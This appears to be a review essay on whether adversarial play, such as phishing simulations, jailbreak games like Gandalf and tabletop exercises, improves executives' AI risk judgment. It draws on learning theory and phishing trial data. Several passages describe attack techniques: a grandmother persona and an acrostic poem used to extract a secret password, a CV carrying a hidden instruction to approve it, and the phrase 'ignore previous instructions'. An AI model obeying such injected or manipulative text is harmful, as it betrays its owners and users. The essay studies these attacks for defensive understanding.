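# Does Hands-On Adversarial Play Change How Decision Makers Perceive AI Risk?

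## What adversarial play is, and what better risk judgment would mean

Adversarial play is an exercise in which people attack a system, or come under attack, in a safe setting to learn about the system's weaknesses. Armies have long trained officers with war games, and hackers compete to break into systems at conferences such as DEF CON. Today the system may be a chatbot, and the players may be decision makers, meaning the executives, board members and senior officials who approve, fund or oversee the use of AI. Organizers hope that an hour or a day of play will improve the judgments these decision makers make afterwards.

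It is hard to say whether adversarial play improves decision makers' judgment of AI risk without first defining better judgment. Someone may leave a session more worried, better informed or more confident and still approve the wrong projects.

### Forms of play

The most common form of adversarial play in ordinary workplaces is the phishing simulation, a fake malicious email that an organization sends its own staff to see who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied one such program at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. About once a month, each employee received a fake email about something like a traffic ticket, a shared document or a change to the vacation policy. For most staff, clicking the link opened a page that revealed the trick and gave advice on spotting the next one. Security trainers call this embedded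 training, meaning that the lesson appears as soon as someone fails.

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), players break into prepared systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) lists websites, cryptography and digital forensics among the usual subjects. Players often start with only a file or a network address and almost no instructions, because working out what to do is part of the game. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes CTFs set as homework in a computer security course in Singapore. The easiest tasks took a single command, and the hardest required students to write a small program that exploited a flaw. Students could guess as often as they liked and immediately saw whether a flag was right and how everyone else was scoring.

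Jailbreaking means getting an AI model to produce something its rules forbid, and a jailbreak game turns this into a contest. The best known is Gandalf, from the Swiss startup Lakera, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. The reporter in ITWeb's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) passed the first level by asking for the password. At the second level, the model had instructions not to reveal it, and the reporter got it by posing as a forgetful grandmother. Later levels add more defenses. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes a similar game in an arcade cabinet, with six chatbot opponents. In one challenge, the player has to persuade a car dealership's chatbot to give away a car.

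Jailbreak games are closely related to prompt injection, in which text makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system may do so. This attack is indirect because the candidate never types anything to the chatbot. An executive who has beaten Gandalf has practiced only the direct version, in which the player attacks by typing to the chatbot.

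A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants play roles in an unfolding crisis. The glossary entry *tabletop materials* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks questions about it. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran three of these exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with equal abilities, few safeguards and freely available weights, and the government lost most of its leverage.

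Other tabletop exercises are closer to board games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of one called Intelligence Rising, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. All four commit to their moves without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then resolves the moves all at once.

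Red-teaming overlaps with adversarial play, but red-teamers attack a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator, mainly to find its faults rather than to improve their own judgment. Gandalf serves both purposes. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) call it a red-teaming platform, and they released 279,000 of its players' attacks as research data.

### Attacker, target and role-player

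These exercises put people in quite different positions, and there is little reason to expect the same lesson from each.

An attacker sees a defense from the outside and can use a chatbot's refusal as a clue about what to try next. An adaptive attacker studies the defense and changes method until something works, and Pfister and colleagues build their account of security around this process. Playing an adaptive attacker for half an hour might give a director a feel for how little a single blocked attempt proves. Playing the attacker also changes who has more power in the exchange. Valentim and colleagues point out that people usually come to a chatbot for help, while their game casts the player as an intruder or master.

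By contrast, an employee who clicks on the vacation email in a phishing simulation learns something about how carefully they read email when busy. They learn very little about how the attacker created the message, and nothing about how well the company's filters work.

Role-players in a tabletop exercise may never touch a computer system. Shamir and colleagues report that their officials had no agreed triggers for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, which is a lesson about institutions. Attacks do happen in such games, and theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. But a player steals a model by announcing it, and the facilitator decides whether the theft works.

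So a good result for one form of play is weak evidence for another. For play to improve risk judgment, players must also apply what they learned in the game to a different setting, which is called transfer. A vivid win or loss can also mislead players about how often such things happen outside the game.

### What decision makers have to judge

The first judgment is whether to approve a deployment. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework now under revision, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. It includes an early "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or deploy a system. NIST's companion guidance, *Manage*, adds that AI may be the wrong solution for a given task.

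Decision makers also have to choose which defenses to fund. NIST advises ranking risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, which is sensible but doesn't settle that choice. A simple defense, meaning a single cheap safeguard such as an instruction to keep a secret or a filter for forbidden words, is tempting. David C warns against relying on filters that block phrases like "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. On this view, ordinary non-AI controls that limit what the system can do are a better investment. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers should have no access to tools that the company would not give a stranger.

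Decision makers also have to know when to distrust an assurance. David C tells buyers to beware of any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises could not independently evaluate the model and had to rely on the developer's risk assessment.

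In each of these judgments, a decision maker can err by approving a leaky system or by rejecting one that is safe and useful. Pfister and colleagues express this trade-off for software developers as V = (1 − λ)Q + λR, where Q is security, R is usefulness to legitimate users and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. A defense that blocks every input maximizes Q but reduces R to zero, and an executive who vetoes every AI proposal does the same.

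### Five outcomes that studies run together

A study may report that play "worked" on the strength of any of these:

- Concern: how worried a person is about a risk. A survey question with a scale from 1 to 7 is enough to measure it.
- Knowledge: what a person can correctly state, for instance that language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. Knowledge need not show up in behavior. Among the company employees in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), falling for phishing was a problem of attention and not of knowledge, even for the most susceptible.
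- Self-efficacy: a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. Valentim and colleagues hoped to raise it with their game, along with awareness of risk, but they report no measurement of either. Phishing simulations may push it the other way, since Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which users came out feeling less capable. A belief in one's ability can rise or fall while the ability stays put.
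- Discrimination: the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones.
- Calibration: the match between how likely a person says events are and how often they happen. If a director gives each of 50 systems a 20% chance of a data leak within a year, about 10 of them should leak.

The last two are the closest to what a board needs, and someone can do well on one and badly on the other. If half of a set of proposals are unsafe, an executive who gives every proposal a 50% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the board tell which ones are unsafe. A colleague who gives all the unsafe proposals 52% and all the safe ones 48% has separated them perfectly, but those estimates are far too low for the unsafe proposals and far too high for the safe ones.

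### More alarmed, or better at judging?

Suppose an executive reviews 20 AI proposals, 10 unsafe and 10 safe, and flags the ones that look unsafe. The hit rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the executive flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe proposals that the executive flags by mistake. Signal detection theory, the part of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, combines them into an index of discrimination:

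d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the flags are no better than chance.

Before a session of adversarial play the executive flags 6 unsafe proposals and 2 safe ones. Here are two ways the same executive might do afterwards:

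| | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | Right out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Outcome A | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.1 | 14 |
| Outcome B | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.1 | 17 |

The executive gets better at telling unsafe proposals from safe ones only in B, though an organizer who counted just the unsafe proposals caught would see the same success in A and B. In A, the executive has become more willing to call any proposal risky, whether or not it is. This general willingness is called response bias. Its usual index is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, and lower values mean the executive flags proposals more readily. The index falls from 0.29 to −0.29 in A and barely changes in B, where it ends at 0.22.

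Real proposals are unlikely to be half safe and half unsafe. If 10 in every 100 are unsafe, the same rates give 6 catches and 18 false alarms before play, 8 catches and 36 false alarms in A, and 8 catches and 9 false alarms in B.

Outcome A can still be worth having. Among the 100 proposals, the executive catches two more unsafe systems but raises 18 more false alarms. That is an improvement if approving an unsafe system does more than nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one, which might be true for a chatbot with access to patient records. But a memo with instructions to flag more proposals could have had the same effect.

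Researchers have mistaken a shift in response bias (how readily people call any headline unreliable) for better discrimination (how well they tell misleading headlines from reliable ones) before. Bad News is a browser game whose players spread misinformation to win followers, on the theory that playing the attacker protects people against real misinformation. Over a million people have played it. *Good News about Bad News* reported clear evidence that the game works, with a medium to large effect on how reliable players found misleading headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gives signal detection results for the same experiment. Response bias shifted by 0.47 standard deviations and discrimination by a statistically undetectable 0.09. Most of the other experiments it lists had similar results, and where discrimination did improve, the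 gain was usually below 0.2.

The big exception was an experiment with 1,002 people in India, where discrimination rose by 0.45. Its participants rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Neither discrimination nor response bias changed detectably. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes another problem, with the choice of test items. If the false posts look believable at the start and the true ones already look doubtful, an increase in general suspicion will mostly lower the ratings of the false posts, which will look like learning.

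These findings are about headlines rather than AI proposals, and they don't show that jailbreak games fail. They do mean that a rise in suspicion between tests before and after play is weak evidence of better risk judgment.

### Which studies can measure what

Researchers can measure discrimination only if they show people safe cases as well as risky ones, which phishing trials in the field usually cannot do. Ho and colleagues recorded clicks on fake phishing emails, so an employee who ignored every email, including genuine ones, would have had a perfect record. Click rates also depend heavily on the bait. In their trial, the average ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about the vacation policy.

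Laboratory tasks can do better. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a 40-item test that mixes phishing with genuine emails and counts the genuine ones that people misjudge. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* also used 40 emails, had people rate each from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and computed d′ from the ratings. Neither design measures calibration, which requires people to state probabilities that can later be checked against events.

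Game logs and tabletop reports measure risk judgment less directly. Gandalf's records show what players typed and whether they extracted the password, but not what they came to believe about AI. The account of Intelligence Rising rests on the reflections of three facilitators who also helped design the game, and they filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

| Kind of study | Concern | Knowledge | Self-efficacy | Discrimination | Calibration |
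|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial of phishing simulations, clicks only | No | No | No | No | No |
| Classroom or laboratory experiment | With a survey | With a quiz | With a survey | With both risky and safe items | With stated probabilities |
| Log of a jailbreak game | No | Indirectly, from the attacks players try | No | No | No |
| Security investment game for managers | With a survey | Indirectly, from what players buy | With a survey | If only some threats deserve the money | With stated probabilities |
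| Facilitators' report on a tabletop exercise | Impressions only | Impressions only | Impressions only | No | No |

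## What theories of learning and risk predict

Theories of learning give good reasons to expect a session of adversarial play to work better than a briefing, but research on how people learn probabilities gives equally good reasons to expect a short session to mislead players about how often defenses fail. Both predictions can be right, depending on the players and the game.

### The case for play

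The American educational theorist David Kolb set out experiential learning theory in a 1984 book. He described learning as a cycle in which a person has a concrete experience, reflects on it, forms a general idea, and tests the idea in a new situation, which supplies the next experience. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a director the password but agrees to write a poem whose first letters spell it out. The director reflects that both requests had the same aim and differed only in wording, and might conclude that a chatbot told to keep a secret will refuse some phrasings of a request and answer others. The director can test this idea at the next level of the game or, if the lesson carries over to work, when a vendor next offers the board a filter.

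People at a briefing get the general idea without the experience behind it. But Kolb's cycle also gives reason to doubt the value of some game sessions. Players who rush through the levels and leave right afterward get plenty of experience but very little reflection, and they test their ideas only on more levels of the same game.

Players can also learn from their mistakes. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe reported in 2001 that, after seeing the right answers to a quiz, people were more likely to correct errors they had made confidently than errors they had guessed. Psychologists call this hypercorrection. An executive who is sure that the instruction "never reveal the password" will work, and then watches it fail, is in a good position to learn from it. This is a reason to ask players for predictions before they start, since those with no opinion have no error to correct.

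Hands-on play may also change how decision makers perceive risk by making it more vivid. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A director can more easily recall carrying out a successful attack than reading "prompt injection" in a risk register. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, conclude that experience often outweighs description when people have both. They cite a study of young drivers, who made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month, their risky driving increased again, though not to its old level. If the effect of a game fades in the same way, a survey at the end of the session will not detect the decline.

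### Learning the odds by trying

Someone who attacks a chatbot learns its failure rate by sampling its responses, while someone who reads a test report sees the rate as a number. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared these two ways of learning with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities of pairs of gambles. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew an outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

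One of the six problems resembles deciding whether to pay for security, because the students could accept a small, certain loss to avoid a rare, large one. They chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The certain loss is slightly better on average, since 10% of 32 is 3.2. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled.

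People who learn odds by sampling tend to choose as if they gave rare events less weight than people who read the odds do. This difference is called the description-experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues found differences in this direction in all six problems they tested. The differences averaged 36 percentage points, although one could have been due to chance.

They suggested two causes. The first was that the students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 chose the gamble, compared with six of the other 13. The second was that students gave more weight to recent outcomes. Outcomes from the second half of their clicks predicted 75% of their choices, against 59% for the first half, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few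 outcomes a person sees.

### Is it psychology or just small samples?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explain almost all of the gap. They took the original data and replaced the true odds of each gamble with the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, the standard account of risky choice, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. On this view, many samplers seemed to dismiss a rare event only because they had never seen it.

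The largest review supports most of Fox and Hadar's argument. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. When participants decided for themselves when to stop, they drew a median of 20 outcomes, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. Small samples were the biggest cause of the gap, but a gap remained in trials where the frequencies people had seen were within a tenth of the true odds. Overall, the gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky.

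Researchers still disagree about what remains of the description-experience gap after correcting for small samples. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes in one experiment. Only the under-representation of rare events in people's samples produced a significant gap by itself, though their modeling did not rule out a smaller gap from other causes. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016), in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found that the gap reversed once they corrected for sampling.

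The dispute matters less for a one-hour session, because players make few attempts in that time and can easily miss a rare event. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If players misjudge the risk mainly because they haven't seen the rare event, telling them the true failure rate should help a good deal. Hertwig and Wulff add that a warning has more effect at the start of a decision than after a run of safe experiences, so it should come before the game.

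### Twenty attempts against five hundred

Suppose each attempt to break a defense has a 1% chance of success, regardless of earlier results. The chance that the defense survives n attempts is then 0.99ⁿ. A player who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of never seeing it fail, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance of breaking it at least once.

| The defense fails on | Chance that a player sees a failure in 20 attempts | Chance that an attacker breaks it in 500 attempts | In 5,000 attempts |
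|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt in 10 | 88% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 attempt in 100 | 18% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 attempt in 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 99.3% |

A game exposes the weakest defense well enough, but it can mislead players about the defense in the second row, which looks solid to most of them and is nearly useless against a patient attacker. No workshop could be expected to show failures that are rarer still. Hertwig and Wulff make the same calculation for doctors and seizures, a side effect that follows about 2 in 10,000 measles, mumps and rubella vaccinations. A doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing one seizure.

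Twenty failed attacks are weak evidence that a defense is secure. By the usual 95% standard, they rule out only attack success rates above about 14%. A player could also use Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After 20 attempts without a success, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and the chance of at least one success in 500 further attempts at 96%. These estimates are unfavorable to the defense because the rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Players become overconfident if, instead of reasoning this way, they take their own failure to break the defense as proof that it can't be broken.

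Sharing results would help. If 30 executives make 20 attempts each, on average about 25 of them will leave without seeing the defense fail, but there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of them will break it. The others can learn from that success only if somebody collects the results.

Real attempts are not independent, which makes the problem worse. A player who types the same trick five times learns little more than from typing it once. An adaptive attacker doesn't repeat tricks like that, so may need far fewer than 500 attempts. But hundreds of attempts from one account are easy to notice, and a company that watches for them may stop the attacker early.

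### Escapes that look like safety

People can misjudge risk because they have seen few failures, or because a near miss has reassured them. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't, because they felt safer.

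Dillon and Tinsley suggest that a near miss can lower this felt risk without changing the probability a person would calculate. If so, an executive could come out of a game with a sensible estimate of the failure rate and still approve a project that is too risky by that estimate. A questionnaire about probabilities would not detect this drop in felt risk.

How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. In Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

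Many computer security events fit either description. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) recounts the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, in which attackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion with fraudulent payment messages. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" and queried it, which prevented about $850 million in further losses. One director might credit alert staff, while another might conclude that the bank would have lost hundreds of millions more if the thieves had spelled the word correctly.

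Confidence after a near miss can be justified, though. Van Steen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schuetz and others in which investors valued companies more highly after a ransomware near miss than after no attack. If a working control stopped the attack, the investors had learned something good about the company. Near misses also don't always make people complacent. In an experiment described in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, people who had a near miss chose safer responses when the experimenters framed the options as gains.

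Play produces near misses by design. An employee who falls for a phishing simulation comes to no harm, and a player may spend ten minutes getting hints about a password from a chatbot without learning it. The research on near misses suggests that what people hear about the near miss from the facilitator, or read on the page after the click, could determine whether they leave more or less careful.

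### Knowing a trick and understanding a system

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little of it for procedures, such as how to bake cookies, probably because people have a fair idea of whether they could follow the steps.

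A jailbreak game teaches players a procedure. The reporter who got Gandalf's password by posing as a forgetful grandmother could probably repeat the trick without knowing why it worked or whether it would work on a customer service system with different safeguards. Players may therefore judge their skill as attackers fairly accurately but badly overrate their understanding of defenses. Overrating that understanding is the more serious problem for decision makers, because their job is to make decisions about defenses, not to jailbreak systems.

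Play could also have the opposite effect. Players who assumed that a chatbot reliably follows its instructions, and then see an attack make it ignore them, may realize how little they understood. An easy way to find out which has happened, suggested by Rozenblit and Keil's method, is to ask players to explain step by step why an attack succeeded and what would have stopped it.

### When the game is too easy

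All of this could leave players too relaxed. A game that most players win is likely to have the opposite effect.

Suppose a game designer wants nine players in ten to win within 20 attempts, because people who never win get bored. The defense must then fail on about 11% of attempts. A player who takes this as typical will overestimate the failure rate of a 1-in-100 defense by a factor of 11. The error makes little difference if an attacker has 500 attempts, since either defense would almost certainly break. It matters more if the company locks an account after five failed attempts and attackers can't easily open new ones. Any one attacker then has about a 5% chance of breaking the 1-in-100 defense and about a 44% chance of breaking the game's defense. The 5% risk might be acceptable for a restaurant booking system, but an executive who has learned only that "these things always break" would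 reject both defenses and might not see the point of the lockout.

Hertwig and Wulff describe a reason such a lesson might last. In the hot-stove effect, one very bad outcome makes a person or an animal avoid an option for good. A cat that has sat on a hot stove lid may never go near another, even a cold one, and so never finds out that most lids are safe. Similarly, an executive who vetoes every chatbot after a bad experience with one never finds out whether the others would have worked.

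Tabletop exercises could cause a similar error even though players don't attack anything. They are closer to description than to experience, since players hear what happens and respond to it. Hertwig and Wulff cite work in which imagining an event, such as being arrested for armed robbery, led people to judge it more likely. They also note that people give higher estimates for a risk when they see it broken into its parts. In a good crisis scenario, officials spend several hours imagining a crisis and seeing it broken into its parts. They may well come away better prepared for that crisis but overestimating how likely it is.

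### Rival predictions

Concern should rise after most forms of play, whether or not anyone's judgment improves. Self-efficacy, the belief in one's ability to do a task, should rise among players who win. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the concept, regarded success at the task as the strongest source of that belief. The theories disagree about calibration, and any change in it should depend on what happens in the session.

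| What the person goes through | Concern | Self-efficacy | Estimates of how often other systems fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a defense and learns its true failure rate and how typical it is | Up | Up | More accurate |
| Breaks a defense that the designer made easy to beat | Up | Up | Too high |
| Fails to break a defense that a patient attacker would beat | Down | Down | Too low |
| Clicks on a fake phishing email, with no harm done | Up or down, depending on how they interpret it | Down | Uncertain |
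| Acts out a crisis in a tabletop exercise | Up | Uncertain | Too high for that kind of crisis |

The first two rows have the same entries for concern and self-efficacy, so researchers can't distinguish a good session from a misleading one by surveying how worried and how capable players feel. A better test would ask players, before and after the game, how likely each of several unfamiliar systems is to fail within a stated number of attempts. The systems should include both weak and strong ones, and the researchers should know their true failure rates. If the case for play is right, players' estimates will move toward the true rates, rising for weak systems and falling for strong ones. If the case for miscalibration is right, estimates for all the systems will rise among players who won and fall among players who lost.

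## Field trials of phishing simulations at work

Researchers have more controlled evidence about phishing simulations than about any other kind of adversarial play. Employers already run these simulations on thousands of staff, so a researcher only has to persuade one employer to teach some staff and leave others untaught. The results suggest that people don't learn a lot from falling for an attack. In a trial with almost 20,000 employees, those who got lessons failed later tests slightly less often than those who didn't, but in another trial with almost 15,000, they failed more often.

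### Easier emails can look like learning

A trial needs an untrained group because some fake emails fool far more people than others. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues showed a control group of about 3,950 employees only an error page when they clicked. In that group, 20.4% clicked on an email about a traffic ticket and 9.0% on one about enrolling for benefits. If the hospital had sent everyone the first email before training and the second after it, the click rate would have more than halved even if nobody had learned anything.

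*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) measured how the difficulty of a fake email's lure, the story it tells, affected click rates at a US financial technology firm. The firm's security staff rated 19 emails on the NIST Phish Scale, which is based on visible errors, such as misspellings and odd links, and on how well the story fits the recipient's normal work. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) also found that staff at an Italian hospital were much more likely to act on a customized email than on a general one. Rozema and Davis point out that many training vendors let clients pick emails from a library with no standard difficulty rating. A company can therefore improve its figures, deliberately or not, by picking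 easier emails.

The most encouraging recent results come from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in a European group through 2024. Each employee received up to ten fake emails, and anyone who fell for one had to finish a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that fooled someone fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year. The researchers had no untrained group. They compared the later figures with January's, from before the mandatory training began, and with a benchmark of 4.1% from KnowBe4, a company that sells such training.

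Learning may explain some of that fall. Emails that played on fear, curiosity, greed or helpfulness all lost effectiveness at a similar rate, which is weak evidence against the idea that the later emails were easier to spot. But individual emails fooled between 0% and 36% of recipients, and nobody received the same one twice, so each employee's later tests differed from the earlier ones. The workforce also changed. When new employees arrived, they made up less than 10% of staff but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. The monthly failure rate was lowest in August, at 2.8%, when many people were on vacation. An untrained group would have had the same emails, vacations and new arrivals, so researchers could have attributed any difference between the groups to the training.

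Tóth and colleagues also conclude that employees who got feedback after failing were 70% less likely to fail again. But they observed only that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Suppose every employee gets ten emails, has a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the average in the study) and never learns anything. About 41% would fall for at least one, and 78% of those would fall for exactly one. Because failures are rare, most people who fail once won't fail again, with or without feedback.

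Several earlier studies with favorable results share this weakness. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three fake emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. Failures fell over time, but Ho and colleagues note that the study had no true control group. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million fake emails at six hospitals, with a median click rate of 16.7%. Employees had lower odds of clicking after repeated campaigns, which could reflect learning, or changes in the emails or the staff.

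### What trials with an untrained group found

Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 19,789 employees to see either the error page or one of four kinds of lesson, and kept them in the same groups for eight months. A lesson was either a page to read or a set of interactive questions, and its advice was either general or about the email the employee had just fallen for. Each group received the same mix of emails. Averaged over the ten lures, about 14% of untrained recipients clicked, compared with about 12% of trained ones, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the researchers estimated that trained staff had 9.5% lower odds of failing (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

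The benefit of training also varied by lure. Training made the biggest relative difference on an email about a problem with a login account, which fooled 3.4% of untrained staff and about 1.1% of trained staff. It made almost no difference on the email that fooled the most people, which was about vacation policy and fooled 31.0% of untrained staff and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group.

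Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that training made employees more likely to fail phishing tests. Over 15 months, a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Employees failed a test if they took a dangerous action, such as typing a password into the fake website or allowing an attachment to run code. Half the employees saw a training page when they failed, and the other half did not. The trained half took 2,730 dangerous actions and the untrained half took 2,155. Each half received roughly 59,000 emails, so the failure rates were about 4.6% and 3.7%.

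The pattern of failures suggests that the training page was responsible. Similar numbers of people in the two halves failed exactly once, but 801 people in the trained half clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. Only repeat failures could have come after someone saw the page.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, by a team that again included Lain, describes a shorter trial at a Swiss company, in which 4,554 participants each received three fake emails over six weeks. Among employees who failed at least one test, 23.6% of the untrained group and 21.2% of a group with a training page failed two. The share who failed all three was 7.9% without the page and 0.7% with it, but those were only ten people and one person. The trained group did not have fewer failures in total than the untrained group, because more of its members happened to fail a first time, before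 they could have seen the page.

Rozema and Davis tested courses that staff took before receiving a fake email, rather than embedded training. At their firm, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, and another 6,026 did the same and also practiced on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 got no course until the study ended. Each person received one fake email within about four months. It fooled 10.5% of trained staff and 9.8% of untrained staff.

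That doesn't justify the paper's title. The untrained group was small because the firm had to train most of its staff to comply with regulations. A rough calculation from the click rates gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks among trained staff to about 3.5 more. That range includes the small benefit that Ho and colleagues found. The courses may have helped against difficult emails, since the comparison with untrained staff was 9 to 10 percentage points more favorable to training on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis are cautious about this, partly because the same vendor wrote both the courses and the test emails.

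Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tested a short message meant to make staff at a large Norwegian hospital uncomfortable about any conflict between their beliefs about phishing and their behavior. They used a randomized encouragement design, in which researchers choose at random what to invite each person to do, and people are free to ignore the invitation. About 830 staff received a questionnaire with or without the message. Only 82 people responded, and 66 of them had usable click records. Of the 32 people who had seen the message, 14 then fell for a fake email, compared with 22 of the 34 who had not seen it.

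The 95% confidence interval for this apparently large effect runs from 45 percentage points fewer clicks to 3 more. The groups did not differ significantly in the main statistical test, which also included 753 people who had not responded.

| Trial | What some staff received | What the researchers counted | With it | Without it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | A lesson after each click | Clicks per email, averaged over ten lures | About 12% | About 14% | −1.7 |
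| Lain and colleagues | A training page after each failure | Dangerous actions per email | 4.6% | 3.7% | About +1 |
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | A training page after each failure | People who failed all three tests, among those who failed any | 0.7% | 7.9% | −7.2 |
| Rozema and Davis | A course before the test | Clicks on one email | 10.5% | 9.8% | +0.7 |
| Yeng and colleagues | A message in a questionnaire | Clicks on one email | 44% | 65% | −21 |

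The two largest differences are based on the fewest people. In the trials that counted thousands of failures, training raised or lowered the failure rate by less than 2 percentage points.

### Most of the staff barely saw a lesson

Embedded training reaches only the people who fail a simulation, and most of them ignore it. Ho and colleagues recorded how long the lessons stayed open and found that over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. For each kind of lesson, between 37% and 51% of the sessions lasted no measurable time, although software that blocks web scripts may explain some of those. Staff finished only 24% of the lessons. They finished first lessons and repeat lessons at almost the same rate, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the training.

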